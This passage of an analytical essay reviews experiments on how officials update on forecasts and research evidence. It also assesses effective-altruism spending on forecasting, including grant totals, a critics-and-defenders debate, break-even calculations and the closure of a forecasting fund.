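Officials initially gave 25% weight to their peers' forecast and about 35% to the researchers' forecast, whether or not they had read the explanation. Six weeks later, the weight on the researchers' forecast had fallen to 7% among officials who had seen only the numbers and to 20% among those who had also read the explanation. An official who started at 0.03 would have moved to about 0.11 at first, then fallen to 0.05 without the explanation or 0.07 with it.

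This is the best experimental support for the Czech organisers' view that officials need reasons as well as numbers. A survey taken on the same day would not have detected any benefit from the explanation. Officials also gave 8.5 percentage points more weight to the kind of information they had said they wanted, which is a reason to start with a decision-maker's own question.

However, the "researchers' forecast" was the average result of earlier trials of urban charter schools, rather than a forecast from a tournament or panel. The explanation described how a study worked, which is simpler than an argument about the future. Nakajima also recruited all participants through one organisation that trains education officials, and tested only one contentious topic.

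### Uncertainty and bad news

Officials may not pay much attention to the range that usually comes with a forecast. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) studied government officials, development-bank staff and researchers, mainly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops. Participants spread probabilities over the possible effects of an aid programme, saw study results, and then gave new probabilities. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied the size of the reported effect and the width of its confidence interval, which shows how precise the estimate is.

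Participants responded more to results that were better than they expected than to worse ones, and they gave too little weight to the confidence intervals. Together, these biases could lead them to expect an effect almost 10% larger than an ideal reasoner with the same starting beliefs would. They were also overconfident. The range they were 95% sure contained the true effect was 31% narrower than it should have been. Officials were no more biased than researchers. People responded more to how precise the results were when they were given the sample size instead of the confidence interval.

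Only 162 of the 526 people eligible at the main workshops completed the survey. They had come to learn about evaluating programmes, so they were probably more interested in evidence than most officials. Some of the results they saw were hypothetical. Hjort and colleagues found no bias towards good news among Brazilian officials, so that bias may depend on the setting. But both studies found that people paid too little attention to how precise the evidence was.

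Specialists may be especially slow to accept bad news. In *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, Ahrenshop, Golden and colleagues asked 280 academics, graduate students and research staff to forecast the results of a trial in Pakistan. Provincial politicians had sent recorded phone messages to voters, who could answer questions by pressing keys. The calls had no significant effect on voters' opinions, but the average forecasts were often more than five times the measured effects.

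Before forecasting how many voters would answer the politician's question, some participants learned that a pilot study had also found no effect. Among participants who said they were unfamiliar with research on technology and government, those who saw the pilot's results gave forecasts 16 percentage points lower than those who did not. Among those who said they knew the subject, the difference was 0.4 points.

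The experts may have thought the researchers had fixed the problem, since the full trial went ahead after the pilot failed. The contrast between experts and others did not appear in forecasts of how many people would pick up the phone. Participants who saw the pilot's results also answered the questions in a different order, so the results may not explain the whole difference. Few of the 280 participants were officials. Still, a funder who shows a discouraging forecast only to specialists should not assume that they will be the quickest to accept it.

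### What officials say should be done

Officials can change their beliefs without changing their recommendations. In the six-week follow-up, Nakajima asked the education officials to rank five policy issues for their local agency and told them that the agency would consider their answers. Officials who had seen the researchers' forecast and the explanation did not rank charter schools significantly higher, even if they worked in places similar to the city in the question. When explaining their views, 35% of the officials who had seen both cited research, compared with 18% of those who had received no information.

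The ranking was a demanding test, because an official can believe that charter schools work and still think that teacher shortages are more urgent. It was also realistic, because officials who receive a forecast on one subject still have to choose between that subject and everything else they could spend time or money on.

*Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments* (Briscese and List, 2024) found a clearer effect when it asked about money. In a pilot study, the Illinois State Treasurer's Office had emailed 7,500 people about college savings accounts, offering some of them $10, $50 or $100 to open one. Only four people opened an account. Briscese and List then invited about 1,200 staff of state treasurers' offices across the country, many of whom run such accounts or similar schemes, to forecast the results, and 143 responded.

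The officials were far too optimistic. On average, they expected 5% of the people offered no money to open an account, or about 94 of 1,875, but only one person did. Half the officials, chosen at random, then saw the pilot's results. For a larger trial with 150,000 people, officials who had not seen these results expected the most effective payment to raise the sign-up rate by about 20 percentage points, while those who had seen them expected about 1 point. In the larger trial, 21 people opened accounts.

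The officials also divided an imaginary $100,000 among four uses.

| Use of the money | Officials who had not seen the results | Officials who had seen them |
|---|---|---|
| Existing programmes | $29,800 | $33,300 |
| Repeat the trial with different people | $30,400 | $22,800 |
| Repeat the trial on a larger scale | $19,400 | $13,000 |
| Test a different idea | $20,500 | $30,900 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one for existing programmes. Seeing the results moved about $14,000 away from the failed idea, mostly into testing something else.

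Briscese and List also argue that the disappointing results made officials less keen on experiments in general. Officials who had seen the results put their chance of joining a meeting about future trials at 60%, compared with 67% for the others (p = 0.09), and fewer clicked on links to learn about trials (4% compared with 11%, p = 0.06). This evidence is weak, since both differences could easily be due to chance and the officials who had seen the results wanted to spend more on new trials.

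The money was imaginary, and the study did not check whether any state stopped paying people to open accounts. Officials whose organisations already used such payments were less likely to call them ineffective. Briscese and List registered their analysis plan in advance for a later survey of the public, but not for the officials' survey. Every official made a forecast before being randomly divided into groups, so the study can't show whether forecasting the result first makes people more willing to learn from it. The sample is small, but officials are hard to recruit. Briscese and List note that Vivalt and Coville needed nearly two years to find 378 participants.

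Other surveys have asked officials to judge hypothetical programmes. The US government's Office of Evaluation Sciences (OES) asked federal employees how much various programmes were worth, and 192 responded, 13% of those contacted. Their valuations rose less than proportionally with a programme's impact. *What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) found that the size of a programme's effect did strongly influence officials' recommendations, along with the programme's feasibility and fit with the local context.

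*Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions* (Vivalt, Coville and KC, 2024) found that policymakers would accept a programme that raised enrolment by 5.4 percentage points less if a local expert recommended it. Most programmes raise enrolment by less than that. Policymakers could therefore follow one trusted local adviser over a panel of distant forecasters, even if the panel had much better evidence.

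### A policy that did change

Hjort and colleagues ran the only one of these experiments that measured government policy. In late 2016, 1,818 Brazilian mayors attended a convention in Brasília for newly elected and re-elected mayors. The researchers invited a random 881 of them to a 45-minute session on sending taxpayers reminder letters, a cheap way to raise revenue. A local instructor presented the results of several trials, showed a sample letter and gave each mayor a printed summary. The main estimate was that letters increased tax payments by 12%.

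About 38% of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities and asked whether they sent reminders. They reached at least one official in 81% of the municipalities. In the uninvited group, 31.7% of respondents said their municipality used reminders. Attending the session raised this share by an estimated 10.3 percentage points (standard error 5.3), so the data are compatible with anything from no effect to an increase of about 21 points.

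This is the effect of attending the session, not of being invited. Hjort and colleagues compared all the invited mayors with all the uninvited ones, then scaled up the difference to allow for the invited mayors who did not attend. Comparing only the attendees with the uninvited mayors would have been misleading, because attendees were younger and better educated than the mayors who stayed away. Since 38% of invited mayors attended, an effect of 10.3 points among attendees implies a difference of about 4 points between the invited and uninvited groups, or roughly 35 extra municipalities.

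One to two years after the session, estimates of the letters' effect were still about 20% closer to the 12% figure than in the comparison group. Only the mayors had been invited, but tax officials' estimates improved too, so the information had spread inside the town halls.

Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that the research findings may not have caused the change. Some mayors may have learned only that reminder letters existed, or been prompted to think about unpaid taxes. A recommendation from the same people, without the evidence, might have worked as well. The session did not increase the use of financial incentives for paying tax, which suggests that it did more than draw attention to unpaid taxes. The researchers relied on what officials told them by phone and could not observe whether more people paid their taxes, so the experiment does not show that the municipalities benefited.

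### What carries over to forecasts about AI

Officials in these experiments usually gave new evidence some weight but kept most of their original view. If they treat AI forecasts the same way, even a dramatic forecast may not change a decision. Suppose an official would support a safety rule if they thought the risk of some disaster was above 10%. They start with an estimate of 2%, then see a panel's forecast of 20%. With the weights from Nakajima's study, their estimate would rise to about 8% that day. Six weeks later it would be about 3%, or 6% if the forecast had come with a clear explanation. The estimate would stay below 10% throughout, so the official would still oppose the rule.

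Officials probably neglect uncertainty in forecasts as well. An official who remembers LEAP's median forecast of 20% for the Millennium Prize Problems, but not how widely the experts disagreed, will be too confident in it.

The experiments also used evidence on programmes whose effects researchers had already measured, such as reminder letters and charter schools, so officials who moved towards the evidence usually became more accurate. With forecasts of unprecedented events, a larger change of mind is not always better, because nobody has measured the chance of such an event and experts on AI disagree about it by factors of a hundred or more. XPT forecasters badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, and an official who gave their forecasts no weight might have been better prepared.

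The decisions differ too. A Brazilian mayor can order reminder letters alone, at little cost and with few objections from voters, whereas a law that restricts AI needs many people's agreement, costs companies money and attracts lobbyists. The mayors also learned what a specific action would achieve, but an official who learns the probability that AI will reach some ability by 2030 still has to work out what to do. A conditional policy forecast, such as the biorisk panel's estimate for DNA screening and protected AI models, is closer to what the mayors received, but nobody can check it yet.

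Forecasts of ordinary policies would be an easier place to start. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts from 100 research projects and found that people overestimated the effects of policies and other treatments, but that the average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be large. *Policy choice and the wisdom of crowds* reports that individual experts picked the more effective of two policies 65% of the time, compared with 86% for the average forecast of 30 experts. An official choosing between two job-training schemes could use such a forecast, and researchers could later check whether it was right.

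### A trial of forecasts themselves

No published trial appears to have given tournament forecasts to randomly chosen decision-makers and then followed their decisions. In 2026 Eva Vivalt wrote in the debate over Abramovitch's post that she knew of no such trial and was working on one to test how forecasts affect decisions in the field. Vivalt is an economist at the University of Toronto who helped found the Social Science Prediction Platform, according to VoxDev's *Eva Vivalt*. *Evidence Transmission Among Policymakers* (Shaukat, Stegmann and Toma, 2024) describes a field experiment with more than 1,000 World Bank employees, but it concerns how evidence spreads inside an institution.

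A decisive trial would need an organisation that makes many similar decisions, such as a large foundation or a national programme that funds local projects. For each decision, the decision-maker would first record their intended choice, their estimate of the key probability and the probability at which they would change their choice. Forecasters would then estimate the same probability for every decision, including those where the decision-maker would not see the forecast. Researchers would randomly assign each decision to one of three treatments.

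| Treatment | What the decision-maker receives |
|---|---|
| Usual process | The ordinary papers |
| Briefing | The ordinary papers and a summary of the main arguments |
| Briefing with forecast | The same papers and summary, with the forecasters' probabilities |

Comparing briefings with and without probabilities would show what the probabilities add. Comparing the briefing without probabilities with the usual process would show whether a clear summary is enough, a possibility the Brazilian trial left open. Colleagues talk to one another, so researchers should assign whole offices to the same treatment where they can. The questions would also have to be new, because officials in any group could look up existing forecasts on public platforms. Writing down an intended choice may itself change what people do, and researchers could measure that effect by adding a group that skips this step.

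The main outcome should be the final decision, measured from signed grants or budgets rather than a survey. The trial should focus on decisions where the forecast and the decision-maker's own estimate are on opposite sides of the threshold, since a forecast is unlikely to change the others. Researchers can identify these decisions in every group because forecasters will have answered all the questions.

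This choice greatly affects how large the trial must be. If 20% of intended decisions change anyway and seeing a forecast raises this to 30%, a trial would need about 290 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If forecasts could affect only one decision in five and the trial included every decision, the average difference would shrink to 2 points, and each group would need about 6,500 decisions. Assigning whole offices rather than individual decisions would raise both numbers. Few organisations make that many comparable decisions, so a trial that did not select them carefully could detect no effect even if forecasts were useful.

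Measuring whether forecasts improve decisions is harder than measuring whether they change them. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026) explains why. If farmers take precautions because a forecast gives an 80% chance of flooding, and no flood comes, they will have lost money compared with farmers who did not see the forecast. Adding more farmers to the trial would not solve this, because they all had the same weather. The paper recommends measuring whether forecasts change decisions. If the forecasts are calibrated and the payoffs are known, researchers can then calculate what those changes are worth on average.

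This problem is worse for forecasts about AI, since a thousand grants could all depend on whether one capability arrives by 2030. A trial could still test whether the forecasts change those grants, and a national AI agency could similarly test whether forecasts change which risks its staff investigate first. To learn whether the changes improved the decisions, researchers would need decisions that depend on many separate events, such as whether each of several hundred projects meets its goals.

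## What forecasting has cost and what it would have to achieve

No published trial has measured how forecasts affect decisions, so funders are left with the rougher question of how much good forecasting would have to do to justify what donors have spent on it. Abramovitch estimates that the effective altruism movement has spent close to $100 million on forecasting. Public grant records account for a little under half of that.

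### The grants on record

Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, lists ten grants on its page *Showing grants tagged "Forecasting"*. They were awarded between March 2021 and February 2025 and total $28.3 million. Several other grants appear only in Open Philanthropy's records, including two to Metaculus worth $8.5 million. The table combines both sources.

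| Recipient | Grants on record | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | $16.7 million | Research on forecasting, including expert panels |
| Metaculus | $11.9 million | Forecasting platform and tournaments |
| University of Maryland | $8.0 million | Two platforms for policymakers' questions |
| Seven others | $2.1 million | Software, AI forecasting systems and small studies |
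| Total | $38.7 million | |

The largest item is the $10,080,000 that Open Philanthropy awarded FRI in early 2025 for three years of work. One of the smallest is a $150,000 grant from Open Philanthropy to FRI to bring together forecasters who disagreed about AI. This grant was probably for the 2023 adversarial collaboration.

A commenter under Abramovitch's post gave the Forecasting Fund's total for 2025 as $15.9 million. This overstates that year's cost, because 63% of it is FRI's three-year grant. Spreading the grant evenly over three years lowers the total to about $9.2 million. Both totals leave out forecasting projects that the funder paid for from other budgets, such as the $532,400 for Metaculus tournaments that Open Philanthropy recorded under risks from advanced AI.

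About $5 million of the $15.9 million went to projects that are not in the table. Adding that $5 million brings the main funder's documented spending to about $44 million. The true figure may be higher because the public records are incomplete. A reader commenting on *Historical EA funding data* (2025) pointed out that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks.

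Abramovitch's $100 million figure covers more than one funder. It includes money for the Good Judgment Project, the Swift Centre and the software maker Sage, and investments in companies such as Manifold, which Open Philanthropy did not fund. About $56 million of the total would have to come from other donors and unpublished grants. That is possible, but Abramovitch gives no itemised list, and some of the descriptions seem to overstate the amounts. For example, Abramovitch says Sage received millions, but the records here show $550,000.

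In 2024 Abramovitch gave an earlier estimate, probably too high, that forecasting received about half as much money as animal welfare. Another commenter thought the ratio was closer to a tenth for Open Philanthropy, and Abramovitch replied that the original estimate came from memory and could be wrong. A reasonable range for the movement's spending seems to be $44 million to $100 million.

Neither figure includes volunteers' time. Abramovitch estimates that people in effective altruism and related circles have spent thousands of person-years on forecasting. Formal panels account for very little of this. If all 339 experts on LEAP answered every monthly survey, they would spend about 3,000 hours a year in total, or one and a half person-years. Hobbyists and staff must therefore have spent most of the time. An evening on Manifold is a much greater loss if it replaces work on AI safety than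 if it replaces television.

### Abramovitch's case and the replies

Abramovitch compares forecasting to cryptocurrency because enthusiasts for both start with a tool they believe in and look for problems it might solve, when they should start with a problem and then choose a tool. One commenter replied that decisions already involve forecasts, since anyone who approves a grant is predicting that the recipient will achieve something. The commenter thought it would be better to write that prediction down and ask outsiders what they think of it.

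The same commenter wondered whether leaders of charities outside AI had ever tried to think of forecasts that would help them. If they have tried and failed, Abramovitch is probably right about their fields, but if they have never tried, there may be easy gains. Abramovitch's criticism fits the US intelligence agencies' market, which produced forecasts before anyone looked for users, much better than it fits the Czech tournament. The criticism is therefore a stronger argument for funding different projects than for funding none.

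Abramovitch then argues that a field with this much funding should have visible results by now. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives this some support. In it, Alexander Berger lists the funder's biggest successes, including saving more than 100,000 lives, helping to create the field of AI safety and improving the lives of more than 3 billion farm animals. Forecasting is not on the list, although Open Philanthropy began funding it in 2015, the same year as AI safety.

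Defenders reply that it is too early to judge. The Founders Pledge staff member who investigated its forecasting grant definitely did not think enough time had passed. Rosenberg points out that FRI is a little over three years old, and that most efforts to fit forecasts to decision-makers' needs began in the last few years. Much of the earlier money went into finding out whether accurate forecasting was possible.

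Berger's letter also contains a little evidence that FRI's work is useful to funders. He cites FRI's study of the XPT when he notes that AI models are reaching benchmarks much faster than most superforecasters and experts predicted. He goes on to say that Coefficient Giving is preparing to act faster in case powerful AI arrives soon. The head of the main funder has therefore used FRI's record of forecasters' past errors to explain his views. But he also cites measurements by METR and Epoch AI and describes AI systems writing large pieces of software, and he does not credit FRI with the change of plan.

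The shortage of public successes is stronger evidence against forecasting if we would expect many such successes when forecasting works. Suppose a donor starts with a 20% belief that forecasting is a great success. The donor thinks a great success would have had a 60% chance of producing a clear public example by now, and a failure would have had a 5% chance of appearing to produce one. Seeing no such example should cut the donor's belief to about 10%. If confidentiality lowers the 60% chance to 20%, the belief should fall only to about 17%. Abramovitch and Rosenberg could therefore agree about every known case and still disagree about how much the lack of public examples counts against forecasting.

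Some donors defend forecasting as hits-based giving, or funding many long shots in the hope that a few will succeed enormously. Abramovitch answers that this works only if donors drop the bets that fail, and asks Rosenberg when it would be reasonable to give up on forecasting. Rosenberg agrees that funders should respond to evidence about which fields do more good, but he does not name a result that would count as failure.

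Berger's letter makes a better case for patience. In 2019 the funder gave $250,000 to a students' side project that trained people for careers in AI safety. It began with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. The project, now called MATS, trains several groups of about 100 people each year and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. A donor who judged it on its first group might have stopped funding it too soon. However, that early grant was small, whereas the University of Maryland received $8 million for its platforms before anyone had shown that officials would use them.

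Abramovitch suggests that funders kept supporting forecasting because it is fun, rewards people for being right when others are wrong, and has become part of the movement's culture, like living in group houses. Someone who spends an evening moving a prediction market on AI from 57% to 53% can also feel that they have made the world better informed.

Habryka, another participant in the 2024 discussion, replied that the movement was interested in forecasting long before game-like platforms existed, and that its relative interest had not grown much in a decade. Lifland partly agreed with Abramovitch, saying that he himself had been "somewhat addicted" to Metaculus and later Manifold, and had spent more time on them than he would endorse on reflection.

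The cultural explanation fits the hobby platforms better than it fits FRI, which has received the most money. Much of FRI's work is asking invited experts to fill in long surveys, which few people would do for fun. The work could also be useful whatever people's motives are. Abramovitch warns Rosenberg that it is hard to see the flaws in a field that pays your salary. This is a good reason to want evidence from outsiders, but Rosenberg could still be right.

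### The 2024 dispute over the grant programme

Most of these arguments had come up two years earlier in the discussion under Tereick's announcement of the programme. In the most popular comment, a reader asked for a robust case that forecasting was an effective use of charitable money.

Several critics asked why, if crowd forecasts are useful, so few companies pay for them. One said that a client told of a 26% chance that Vladimir Putin will lose power within two years will often respond "so what?", because the forecast doesn't cover what would happen to Russia or Ukraine afterwards. Another commenter thought that even a modest improvement on experts' forecasts should be worth billions of dollars to banks and insurers.

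Michael Dickens replied that executives may not want accurate forecasts, because an executive gets only a small part of the gain when a good forecast raises the share price but suffers all the embarrassment if it shows they were wrong. A critic asked why business owners, who would get the gains, do not buy forecasts either. Tereick suspected a free-rider problem, in which nobody wants to pay to work out how to make judgemental forecasting useful because others could then copy the method.

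The lack of customers is fairly strong evidence against the value of forecasts on ordinary business questions. It is weaker evidence against the value of forecasts of AI catastrophes, because no company has much reason to pay for those on everyone else's behalf. That is the usual argument for funding them with charitable money.

Lifland made the most detailed comparison with other uses of the money. He judged that most of Open Philanthropy's forecasting grants had much lower expected value than its AI safety grants. He defined forecasting as general platforms and work in which many people each spend a little time on a question, and excluded research groups such as Epoch AI. He found the publicly visible benefits of Metaculus and INFER underwhelming for their cost, and doubted that private influence on decision-makers made up for the shortfall.

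His view depended partly on how soon he expected AI to surpass humans. He thought there was about a 15% chance of this happening by around 2027, so he placed a high value on direct safety work. He belonged to two forecasting groups himself. He later wrote that he had probably overstated some points and was not confidently claiming that the programme should not exist.

He also named forecasting projects he would be keener to fund. One was to ask people with both expertise and strong forecasting records about dangers from AI, so that companies could use the answers in their safety policies. FRI's biorisk panel later did something similar, but with experts and superforecasters in separate groups.

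Ozzie Gooen, who works in forecasting, agreed with much of Lifland's criticism and considered at least 95% of Manifold useless, but compared forecasting to accounting. Accounts rarely lead to one large, clear decision, but an organisation that keeps them will usually be better run. Gooen thought that effective altruism could reasonably spend 5% to 30% of its resources on research and evaluation for its own use, and perhaps a fifth of that on developing better methods. That implies 1% to 6% for new methods, including forecasting. These figures are rough guesses.

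Tereick, replying for the funder, conceded that judgemental forecasting had been less successful than people might have expected ten years earlier. But Tereick argued that more accurate information should lead to better decisions, and that there were plausible reasons why useful methods might spread slowly. Tereick added that forecasting had received only about 1% of Open Philanthropy's spending, so it did not need to become a huge industry to justify the cost.

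In 2025, the $15.9 million for forecasting was still a small share, at most 1.6%, of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed. This limits how much money could have been wasted, but it does not show that the money was well spent. The $15.9 million could have gone to other grants, and a large funder has dozens of projects that each cost about 1% of its budget.

Tereick and Abramovitch also disagreed about where the money had gone. Abramovitch said platforms had received the overwhelming majority, and nobody was paying small teams of good forecasters to compete on important questions. Tereick thought this was broadly true but exaggerated, because FRI is not a platform and Metaculus also sells the services of professional forecasters. The records suggest that the platforms at Metaculus and Maryland accounted for about 70% of the money in the table that Open Philanthropy had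 awarded by then. The 2025 grant to FRI reduced the platforms' share to about half.

### How much money forecasts would have to redirect

A simple formula gives the point at which a forecasting programme pays for itself:

Money redirected × gain per redirected dollar × share of credit = cost

The money redirected is the money that donors or governments moved from one use to another after seeing a forecast. A gain of 20% means each dollar does as much good in its new use as $1.20 would have done in the old one. The share of credit is how much of the decision is attributed to the forecast rather than to other influences.

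If redirecting a dollar produces a gain of 20% and forecasts get half the credit, each redirected dollar counts for 10 cents, so forecasts have to redirect ten times their cost to break even. The table shows how this multiple changes with other inputs. All the inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured them.

| Gain per redirected dollar | Share of credit | Needed to cover $100 million | Needed to cover $44 million | Needed to cover $15.9 million |
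|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Half | $1 billion | $440 million | $159 million |
| 10% | A quarter | $4 billion | $1.76 billion | $636 million |
| 50% | Half | $400 million | $176 million | $64 million |
| 100% | All | $100 million | $44 million | $15.9 million |

On the assumptions in the first row, forecasts would have to redirect about as much money as Coefficient Giving directed in all of 2025 to cover $100 million in costs. To cover $15.9 million, they would have to redirect about as much as Coefficient Giving gave to technical AI safety that year, which was $157 million. They could do this over several years, and most of the $15.9 million is for several years of work. FRI alone receives about $3.4 million a year, so its forecasts would have to redirect about $34 million a year.

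The best-documented case, the benchmark programme that the XPT helped to inspire, redirected at most $25 million. On the same assumptions, which give the XPT half the credit, it was worth $2.5 million. It would take 40 cases like it to cover $100 million, or about 18 to cover $44 million. Half the credit is probably too generous, since Open Philanthropy had several other reasons to fund harder tests of AI agents. With a tenth of the credit, the case is worth $500,000. Its value could be negative if the benchmarks sped up dangerous AI, as some people feared.

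The estimate is more favourable if forecasts influence much larger budgets. Vivalt is extremely confident that organisations and governments interested in forecasts together spend more than $100 billion a year, but expects the vast majority to do nothing substantive with the forecasts. Suppose that forecasts inform 1% of this spending and redirect 5% of that portion, or $50 million a year. If the redirected money does 20% more good and forecasting gets half the credit, the benefit is $5 million a year. A donor who thinks that an average government dollar does only a tenth as much good as a charitable one should value this at $500,000 a year.

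Abramovitch distrusts arguments that multiply a small percentage by a huge number, because people are bad at estimating small percentages. Vivalt replied that the 1% was meant as an open question about a share of spending, not a small probability of success. Vivalt also suggested that people who know of confidential uses should pool them and roughly estimate their value. Such an estimate would be far more informative than the invented figures above, though most of the people making it would be supporters of forecasting.

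The formula, like the value of information, gives no credit to a forecast that leaves a decision unchanged. It also leaves out decisions that don't move money, such as laws and company safety rules, and these may be where AI forecasts matter most. FRI's first biorisk panel estimated that certain safeguards would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. If AI reached that level and the estimate was right, the panel's work would prevent at least 8.5 expected deaths a year by making governments and companies one percentage point more likely to adopt the safeguards.

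That is about $400,000 for each death prevented if all of FRI's $3.4 million a year is counted as the cost. If the panel had raised the chance of adoption by ten percentage points, the cost would fall to about $40,000. The result depends almost entirely on how much the forecast changed the chance of adoption, and there is no public evidence about that.

### What to compare forecasting with

Rosenberg thinks FRI belongs in the same category as AI policy think tanks and organisations that collect data for everyone to use, such as Our World in Data and Epoch AI. The benefits of all these organisations are diffuse and hard to measure. The same funder supports some of them, so their costs are easy to compare. According to Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)*, Epoch AI received $4,132,488 over two years, or about $2.1 million a year. FRI's grant, made in the same month, is about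 60% larger per year.

When FRI is compared with think tanks and public data projects, citations and readers count as evidence of impact. Abramovitch accepts that Our World in Data could measure its impact by how often people cite it and use it to look things up. FRI does reasonably well by that standard, but the standard is lenient. Rosenberg himself has been disappointed by most attempts to evaluate such organisations, so FRI could match its peers without anyone knowing whether they are worth the money. Abramovitch adds that diffuse benefits are no reason to fund FRI over other organisations whose benefits are also diffuse.

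A critic of Rosenberg's proposed a harder test, in which FRI would compete with AI safety projects for money, arguing that his defence of forecasting would be mostly empty without its arguments about AI. Rosenberg broadly agreed, since most of FRI's funding has gone to work on AI. He suggested that funders treat "AI measurement" as a separate field, alongside technical research and governance, because evidence about the size of each risk helps people in those fields choose what to work on.

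AI safety grants are a difficult standard for forecasting grants to meet. Coefficient Giving more than tripled its spending on technical AI safety between 2024 and 2025, and Berger writes that funding and talent were now the main limits on progress. Coefficient Giving divided the $157 million among more than 200 grants, an average of less than $800,000 each. FRI's grant of $10.08 million would have paid for about 13 of them. On this comparison, FRI has to do more good than 13 typical safety projects, which is close to the test that Lifland thought most forecasting grants failed.

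The break-even sum also depends on what the money would otherwise have funded. Suppose a dollar for AI safety does twice as much good as the dollars that forecasts redirect, perhaps because those come from ordinary government budgets. The forecasts funded by the $15.9 million would then have to redirect $318 million instead of $159 million to break even. If they mainly redirect AI safety money, the dollars spent and redirected do equal good, and the sum remains $159 million. The break-even sum is therefore lower when forecasts improve the choices of the funder that paid for them.

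Abramovitch's own comparison, with freeing hens from cages and preventing malaria deaths, is an even harder standard to meet, because animal and health charities can count their results directly. Much AI safety research could not meet it either. AI safety grants seem the right standard for deciding whether FRI should get the next dollar, since the same donors would fund both for the same purpose. Think tanks and data projects are a better guide to the kind of evidence to expect from FRI.

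### The closing of the Forecasting Fund

A funder that had seen the confidential evidence closed its forecasting programme in March 2026, just over two years after making it a separate focus area. When Tereick defended the programme in 2024, the time allowed for judging its success was five to ten years. The early closure does not necessarily mean that the field has failed.

It may have been one, but Coefficient Giving gave no reason and still funds some forecasting. In December 2025, less than four months before the closure, it announced a request for proposals in its newsletter, for projects that use AI to improve forecasts and support good decisions. FRI's three-year grant should last until about early 2028.

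Coefficient Giving may have concluded that promoting forecasting in general was not working, decided that forecasts about AI should compete with other AI projects for funding, or simply reorganised its staff. Any of these would explain why it closed the fund but kept some of the grants. The closure does show that it no longer wanted a separate budget for forecasting, such as the one Tereick's programme had.

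Abramovitch was pleased by the news but still expected Coefficient Giving to award at least $5 million for forecasting in 2026 or 2027. If that is right, spending will fall by up to two-thirds from $15.9 million in 2025. Much of the fall would come from the timing of FRI's grant, since spreading that grant over three years reduces the 2025 figure to $9.2 million.

One commenter expected the change to make forecasting grants more useful, because staff would presumably judge them by the same criteria as the fund's other grants. A forecasting project that wins money against technical safety research has passed a harder test than one that competed only with other forecasting projects. The next clear sign may therefore be whether FRI's support is renewed around 2028, and on what scale. But outsiders will find it harder to add up the spending, because fewer grants will be labelled "forecasting".

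### Cheaper forecasts from AI

Human forecasts are expensive. The Maryland grant alone comes to about $40 for each of the 200,901 forecasts in RAND's archive, and a question needs dozens of forecasts. The true cost could be higher, because RAND later took over the platform, or lower, because the grant also paid for a second one. Rosenberg thinks AI may soon make high-quality forecasts more than 100 times cheaper and faster, which would bring the cost down to about 40 cents each.

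If a $15.9 million programme became 100 times cheaper, it would cost $159,000 and, on the original assumptions, would need to redirect only $1.59 million. Redirecting a single grant could be enough. But forecasting organisations also pay for writing questions, testing methods and meeting officials. If producing the forecasts accounts for half of the cost and only that half becomes 100 times cheaper, the programme would still cost about $8 million and would need to redirect about $80 million.

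AI may reduce some of the other costs too. According to Longterm Wiki's *FutureSearch — Forecasting Question Automation*, Open Philanthropy gave FutureSearch $356,000 to automate question writing, which it considered a key bottleneck to wider use. Open Philanthropy also gave the company Mantic $610,000 to improve language models' forecasts and apply them to AI governance, and paid for FRI's work on a benchmark for such models. Including funding for Metaculus' tournaments for language models, these grants total about $1.6 million, or 4% of the money in the table.

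However, price rarely kept officials from using forecasts. Analysts in the US intelligence agencies had free access to their prediction market but hardly ever cited it. LEAP's results and Metaculus' forecasts are free online. Cutting the cost of producing a free forecast helps the donor who pays for it, but gives officials no new reason to read it.

AI could increase the use of forecasts in other ways. Rosenberg reports that decision-makers particularly want to upload confidential documents, which they can't share with a public crowd. With AI, they could also ask their own question on the day a decision is due and get a detailed explanation with the answer. That would help officials whose question nobody has asked or who would otherwise get the forecast too late, but not those whose superiors send back any submission with a percentage in it.

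Lifland expects AI forecasters to improve a great deal but worries that they will not persuade people, because many beliefs depend more on status and social circles than on evidence. An AI forecast also lacks the respected names that helped Czech officials share a report with their colleagues. Abramovitch is more dismissive, remarking that people in almost every field can claim AI will transform it.

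Cheap AI forecasts will also make human panels harder to justify. Once an official can get a fairly good forecast for a few cents, a panel that costs millions is worth only what it adds to that forecast. A panel may still add a lot to forecasts about AI progress and conditional policies, where AI systems have been weaker, and researchers will need some human forecasts to compare with the AI ones. On most other subjects, donors could instead pay people to work inside ministries and foundations and find out which decisions are still open and what would change them.
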